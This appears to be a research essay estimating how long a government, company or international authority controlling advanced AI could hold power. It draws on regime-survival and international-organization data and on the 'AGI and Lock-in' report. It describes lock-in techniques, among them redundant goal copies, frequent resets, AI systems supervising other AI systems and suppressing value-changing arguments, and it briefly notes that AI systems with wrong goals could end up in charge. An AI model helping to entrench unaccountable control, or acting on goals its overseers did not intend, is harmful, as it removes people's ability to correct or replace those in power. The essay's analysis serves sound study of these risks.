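Both studies measured tools that helped human police and soldiers, so neither settles what would happen with advanced AI. If every soldier were a machine, a protest could no longer succeed by persuading soldiers to stand aside, and neither study has data on that situation. One also cannot simply extrapolate the results. If taken literally, they imply that four standard deviations of extra police AI would cancel the effect of the weather in China, but Beraja and colleagues plotted its effect only up to two standard deviations above the average. They also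 caution that China does not yet owe its stability mainly to AI.

Digital surveillance could make a ruler better or worse informed about what people think. Frantz and colleagues suggest that it may ease the problem that frightened people hide their views. But Karpa found that surveillance also makes people hold back their opinions, so a system that learned from what they said in public could mistake fear for support. A system that also read their private messages and tracked their movements would be harder to fool, at least until people learned what it was watching.

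Opponents could use AI as well. 80,000 Hours points out that new technology might help people share information and organize resistance. In Kuran's model, a small change in what people expect others to do can start a revolt, so a brief failure of censorship might trigger one. Whether the rebels could defeat a machine army is much more doubtful.

### Outside powers

Foreign states would remain a threat even to a body that had replaced its own population with machines. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. AI would remove this danger only for a body that got far enough ahead of everyone else and stayed there. 80,000 Hours thinks this is possible, since a state with much better AI might conquer its rivals or threaten them into submission. It could then watch for anyone catching up.

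The body's lead in AI might not last, since another country could reinvent, buy, copy or steal the technology, as 80,000 Hours also observes. AI needs chips, electricity and data centers, and an enemy can bomb them, hack them or cut off their supply. A government whose soldiers and officials were all machines would be especially exposed, because if it lost its data centers, it could lose its army and its administration at the same time.

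Dependence on a foreign supplier would also remain a danger. Several communist regimes in Eastern Europe fell soon after Soviet support ended, and Bahrain's monarchy needed Saudi troops in 2011. A small state that rented its machine police from a foreign company or government would be dependent in the same way, and the supplier might be able to switch the machines off.

80,000 Hours considers lasting totalitarian rule unlikely, partly because rivals are hard to overcome. For the next century, it roughly estimates a 25 percent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that someone will then try it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed, for a total of about 0.3 percent. The 5 percent estimate is the most open to dispute, since it partly reflects the assumption that other countries and the regime's own citizens will resist. If the chance of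 success were 50 percent, the total would be about 3 percent.

The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted by 80,000 Hours, estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He would lower that to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 percent if only one country remained. He admits that this involves guesswork, but if he is even roughly right, the existence of other countries matters more than anything that happens inside the regime.

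The answer also depends on what kind of body controls the AI. A company has to worry first about its own government, which can seize its offices, arrest its executives or cut off its electricity, unless the company has become stronger than the state. A government has to worry about its rivals. An international authority that every country had joined would have no outside enemy, so its members would be the main check on it. They could check it only if they kept enough independent force and AI to resist it.

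## How long could such a body last, and what would its design change?

Nobody has yet held lasting control of advanced AI, so any estimate of how long such control could last has to use the failure rates of existing institutions. A government that controlled the systems would resemble the autocracies that Geddes and colleagues counted, which failed at rates from about 2 percent a year for monarchies to about 13 percent for military regimes. An elected government would be more like the democracies, at least until its leaders used AI to keep themselves from being voted out.

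A company or small group is harder to classify. If one person decides everything, it resembles a personalist regime, and if a board can replace the leader, it looks more like a party regime. But it has no territory and operates under a government, which it may outlast, as many firms have. Data sets on regimes exclude such bodies. Perhaps the closest precedent is the English East India Company, which governed much of India with its own army. In 1858, after a rebellion that began among the company's soldiers, the British government took over its territory and army.

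An international authority is better compared with other international organizations than with either of these. Its members are states, which can leave or stop paying, and it usually has no soldiers.

### How often international organizations end

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 international organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) had ceased to exist, after lasting 23 years on average. Scholars of international relations had long assumed that such organizations rarely die.

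The average lifespan of the organizations that have ended understates how long such organizations last, as it would for regimes. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also gives the share that ended in each decade, which can be converted into a yearly rate.

| Decade | Share of organizations that ended | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 19% | 2.1% |
| 1930s | 25% | 2.9% |
| 1940s | 29% | 3.4% |
| 1980s | 5% | 0.5% |
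| 1990s | 18% | 1.9% |
| 2000s | 8% | 0.8% |

Peaks in the deaths of international organizations coincide with the world wars, the Great Depression and the end of the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a follow-up study by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, identifies outside shocks as a leading factor.

An organization that faced each decade's rate from the 1910s to the 2000s would have had about a 15 percent chance of lasting the century, close to the 13 percent estimated for a monarchy. The oldest organizations did better, with 14 of the 47 that existed on the eve of the First World War (30 percent) still running in 2015. Eleven of the 14 dated from before 1900, so they had already come through their early years, when the risk is highest. The risk falls after about 30 years, though it would also appear to fall if the fragile organizations ended first.

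Purpose also matters. After adjusting for size, region and other features, technical and scientific organizations had about 40 percent lower risk of ending than economic ones. Security organizations had about 80 percent higher risk of ending without a successor or merger. An authority over advanced AI could be either kind. Setting safety standards would be technical work, like that of the Universal Postal Union, which dates from 1874 and still exists. Holding the most powerful military technology in the world would make it a security organization. Only two security organizations existed in 1914, and neither survived the First World War and its aftermath.

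Organizations with more members lasted longer, and global ones ended less often than regional ones (28 percent versus 41 percent). A worldwide membership may spread the risk, since a crisis in one region leaves members elsewhere who still want the service. But successful organizations also attract members, so size may partly result from success.

The 39 percent figure counts major and minor organizations together, from the League of Nations to the International Wool Study Group. In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) call an organization major if it has many members, strong institutions or a large staff. They find that 10 percent of major organizations had died, compared with 33 percent of minor ones. An AI authority would probably be major. But many major organizations are only a few decades old, so the 10 percent figure does not imply a 90 percent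 chance of lasting a century. Member states dissolved the League, a major organization, because they thought it had performed badly, despite the high cost of building the United Nations in its place.

The European Commission of the Danube, founded in 1856, had powers that an AI authority might need. It ran its own ships, police and courts and collected dues from shipping. It lasted 83 years, until 1939, but the group that controlled it changed after the First World War, when the peace settlement removed Russia, Austria, Germany and Turkey from its membership.

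Members can also leave by choice. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers 1815 to 2014, one departure can make no difference, but several raise the risk that the organization dies. The exit of a region's dominant state can prompt reforms that strengthen the organization. This last finding may not apply to an AI body, because a powerful state that left could take its data centers with it.

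### Survival in name only

An organization can also keep operating while achieving little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted 70 economic organizations between 1948 and 2013 by whether they were active and whether their members traded as much as a standard model predicts from economic size, distance and similar factors. About 52 percent were alive and functioning, 38 percent were zombies (still active, but with members trading less than predicted) and 10 percent were dead.

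The test is rough because trade can fall short for reasons unrelated to the organization. The test also misses organizations that find new work. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but later built what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa.

Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, writes that international organizations "very rarely die outright", which seems to contradict the 39 percent. Part of the difference is that the two define death differently. Gray treats the body that coordinated Marshall Plan aid to Europe as one organization that changed its mission and became the OECD in 1961. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organization as dead, and its replacement as a successor, when the replacement substantially changes the mandate or membership.

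Gray also points out that dormancy can be useful, since it preserves an organization's legal authority at little cost until members want to use it again. In 2012, for example, the Arab Maghreb Union held its first full meeting in 18 years.

Dormancy would be much more dangerous for an authority over AI. A dormant authority could keep meeting, publishing reports and inspecting whatever its members chose to show it while states or companies kept the real control. Thirty percent of the organizations from 1914 lasted the century. If the ratio of living organizations to zombies in Gray's sample also applied to those survivors, only about 17 percent of the original group would have lasted the century and still done their job.

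### The rate that a century requires

For a 90 percent chance of lasting 100 years, a body needs a yearly failure rate of

h = 1 − 0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.1 percent

That is about a twentieth of the rate for monarchies. Even in the 1980s, the calmest decade in the table above, international organizations ended about five times as often.

The historical record is too short to establish a rate that low. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a rate is no higher than 0.1 percent a year takes about 3,000 years of combined experience without a failure, such as 30 bodies each lasting a century. The data from Geddes and colleagues cover 4,587 country-years and include about 226 failures.

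So the rate for a body that controls AI is very uncertain, and that uncertainty changes its estimated chance of lasting a century. Suppose that rates of 2 percent and 0.1 percent a year are equally likely. The chance of lasting a century is 13 percent at the first rate and 90 percent at the second, which averages to about 52 percent. Using the average rate instead gives 35 percent, which is too low for the same reason that an average misleads when some regimes are much safer than others. The table shows how the chance of lasting a century depends on how likely the lower rate is.

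| Probability that the rate is 0.1%, not 2% | Chance of lasting 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 21% | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| 100% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

Over 500 years or more, nearly the whole estimate comes from the possibility that the lower rate is right. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether AI can produce a rate far lower than any regime type has had, and hardly at all on whether the comparison is with monarchies or party regimes.

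Watching the body would not quickly show which rate applies. It would have a 97 percent chance of surviving its first 30 years at the lower rate and a 55 percent chance at the higher one, so surviving that long would raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50 to 64 percent.

### When control changes hands

The AI systems would still exist after the body that controlled them fell, and the more likely danger is that somebody else would take control of them. More than half of autocratic breakdowns lead to another autocracy, and international organizations often pass on their work too. Of the 218 international organizations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data that ended, successors replaced 61, and another 40 merged with or joined other organizations.

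Suppose a body has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, and after half of such failures the AI passes to another group that nobody can vote out. The first body has a 13 percent chance of lasting a century, but the chance that control stays in unaccountable hands throughout is 37 percent. In nearly a quarter of cases, control has changed hands at least once and the public has never regained a say.

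Estimates of how long such a body would last should therefore distinguish one group's time in charge from the time control stays concentrated, which can be much longer. Whoever seizes control could also be worse than the previous holder, because a violent takeover rewards skill at hacking and force, which is poor evidence of skill at governing.

### The case for a failure rate near zero

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make an institution stable for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They mostly leave aside how likely such stability is.

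They first argue that an institution could store its founders' goals in digital minds and use spare copies to correct errors. For example, suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption in a year, independently of the others, and the institution resets all of them every year to match the majority. With three copies, the yearly chance that most are corrupt is about 0.03 percent. With five, it is about 0.001 percent, and the goals would have a 99.9 percent chance of lasting a century intact.

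Keeping working systems loyal to those goals is harder, because a system that learns about the world may come to value different things. Finnveden and his coauthors suggest that the institution start up an unchanged copy to judge any new or important question, and often reset working systems to a state it has tested. Other AI systems would supervise those that need to keep learning. If some argument kept changing the systems' values, a cautious institution could suppress that argument, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology.

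The institution would also have to stop anyone else from overthrowing it. If it already had uncontested military and economic power, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered people and, at the extreme, assign one to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and the price was expected to fall.

Copies do not protect against a shared flaw, a hack or a war that hits all of them at once. If such an event had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the institution would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century. Whether it could meet the 90 percent target therefore depends mainly on shared failures. Finnveden and his coauthors name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need.

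The argument also rests on demanding assumptions:

- Someone has to learn how to give AI systems the intended goals. Finnveden and his coauthors think this would be easier for a dominant institution, which could make do with human-level systems and afford slow, expensive checks. If nobody manages it in time, they expect AI systems with the wrong goals to end up in charge.
- The institution has to be dominant already. Their central case is one that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create.
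- Its leaders have to want its goals to stay fixed, and may have to accept stagnation as the price.

Advanced AI might remove the deaths of leaders as a cause of instability, but the evidence suggests a modest gain. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when cited, suggests that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without aging. That fits the finding that most dictators lose power in ways other than natural death.

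The writer Holden Karnofsky relied on the idea of lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* defends the idea much more fully, but it is still an argument about technology that does not exist.

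The historical record fits well with the idea that an institution would not have to be stable from the start. It could secure itself for a few decades and use that time to secure itself for longer. If its failure rate began at 2 percent a year and halved every 20 years, it would have a 46 percent chance of lasting a century and a 45 percent chance of lasting forever. It would have a 45 percent chance of failing in its first 40 years, but if it survived them, it would have about an 82 percent chance of never failing.

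### Design choices and the evidence for them

During those early decades, the body would probably still need people, so the experience of past regimes would be most useful then. The table grades the evidence that each design choice would help the body last. "Strong" means several studies agree and at least one compares the same states before and after a change. "Weak" means the evidence is indirect or mixed, and "absent" means none of the studies above tested the choice itself.

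| Design choice | Evidence | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Written succession | Strong | Kings faced about two-thirds less risk of deposition under primogeniture |
| Collective leadership | Weak | It helps regimes survive a leader's death, but juntas fail fastest |
| Divided control of force | Weak | Rival forces help defeat coups but may provoke them |
| Consent of the governed | Weak | Regimes with broad support last longer, but few studies measure belief |
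| Consent of the staff | Absent | Refusals helped to end regimes, but nobody measured the staff's beliefs beforehand |
| Safe exit for leaders | Absent | Rates of punishment show what leaders fear, not what a promise of safety does |

Even the strong grade for written succession rules needs qualifying, because the best evidence is about how long kings kept their thrones, not how long regimes lasted. A succession rule also works only if the successor is able and willing to take over. The Arab Maghreb Union's meetings stopped in 1994 because Libya refused to take its turn in the rotating presidency. In a body that controls AI, the rule would also have to give the successor the access codes.

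Collective leadership is common among international organizations, yet by the estimate above these organizations have ended about as often as monarchies. Having several leaders prevents one person's death or misjudgment from bringing down the body, but it also creates rivals who can paralyze it. The League of Nations, the Danube Commission and Bolivia's junta all had collective leadership.

Dividing control of force involves a similar tradeoff. If each member of an international authority held part of the AI systems, no single member could easily seize all of them. But a member that left could take its part with it, and several departures at once could end the authority. If three members each held a key and all three keys were needed, each member would have a veto. If any two keys were enough, the authority could survive the loss of one member, but two members could combine against the third.

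The evidence that consent of the governed helps a government survive is weak even for ordinary regimes, and AI might reduce the body's need for people's cooperation. For an international authority, the consent of member governments clearly matters, because they can withdraw money and staff. Their citizens could disapprove for years without affecting its survival.

The nearest evidence on staff comes from Gray's work on economic organizations, which were more likely to stay active if they could attract talented people and let them make policy. A report for Caricom, the Caribbean trade organization, found that young professionals tended to stay only long enough to improve their CVs. But people can stay for a good job without believing in the organization's right to rule, so a body that depended on a few people to run its AI would need to know whether they stayed out of conviction or for the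 salary.

A safe exit for leaders might not make the body last longer. If it makes them more willing to give up power, the body might end sooner but more peacefully.

If a regime starts with a 2 percent yearly risk of failure, reaching the 90 percent target would take three design rules that each cut that risk by about two-thirds, as much as primogeniture cut the risk to kings. One such rule would give a 51 percent chance of lasting a century, two would give 79 percent and three would give 92 percent. Nobody has found three independent rules that each work that well.

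### Lasting long and ruling well

How long a body would last is a separate question from how well it would govern. Gray warns that an active organization may accomplish little of value, and adds that decline can be the right end for one that has done its job. Primogeniture kept kings on their thrones even when it produced incompetent ones.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue that a stable institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could be an existential risk, but that some stability may be necessary to protect basic rights or democracy. They raise the possibility of an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people have endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. It would require much of the same technology as a permanent dictatorship, but with different instructions about whom to obey.

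A fixed term would be a simpler safeguard. Few international organizations have one, and only four of the 218 deaths that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted happened because a founding treaty expired. One was the European Coal and Steel Community, which ended in 2002. A body with a fixed term would end unless its members renewed it, so its opponents would not have to overthrow it. If it needed renewal every 20 years and had an 80 percent chance each time, it would have about a 41 percent chance of reaching its hundredth year, even with no other risks. That is far below 90 percent, but its members would still be able to refuse each extension.
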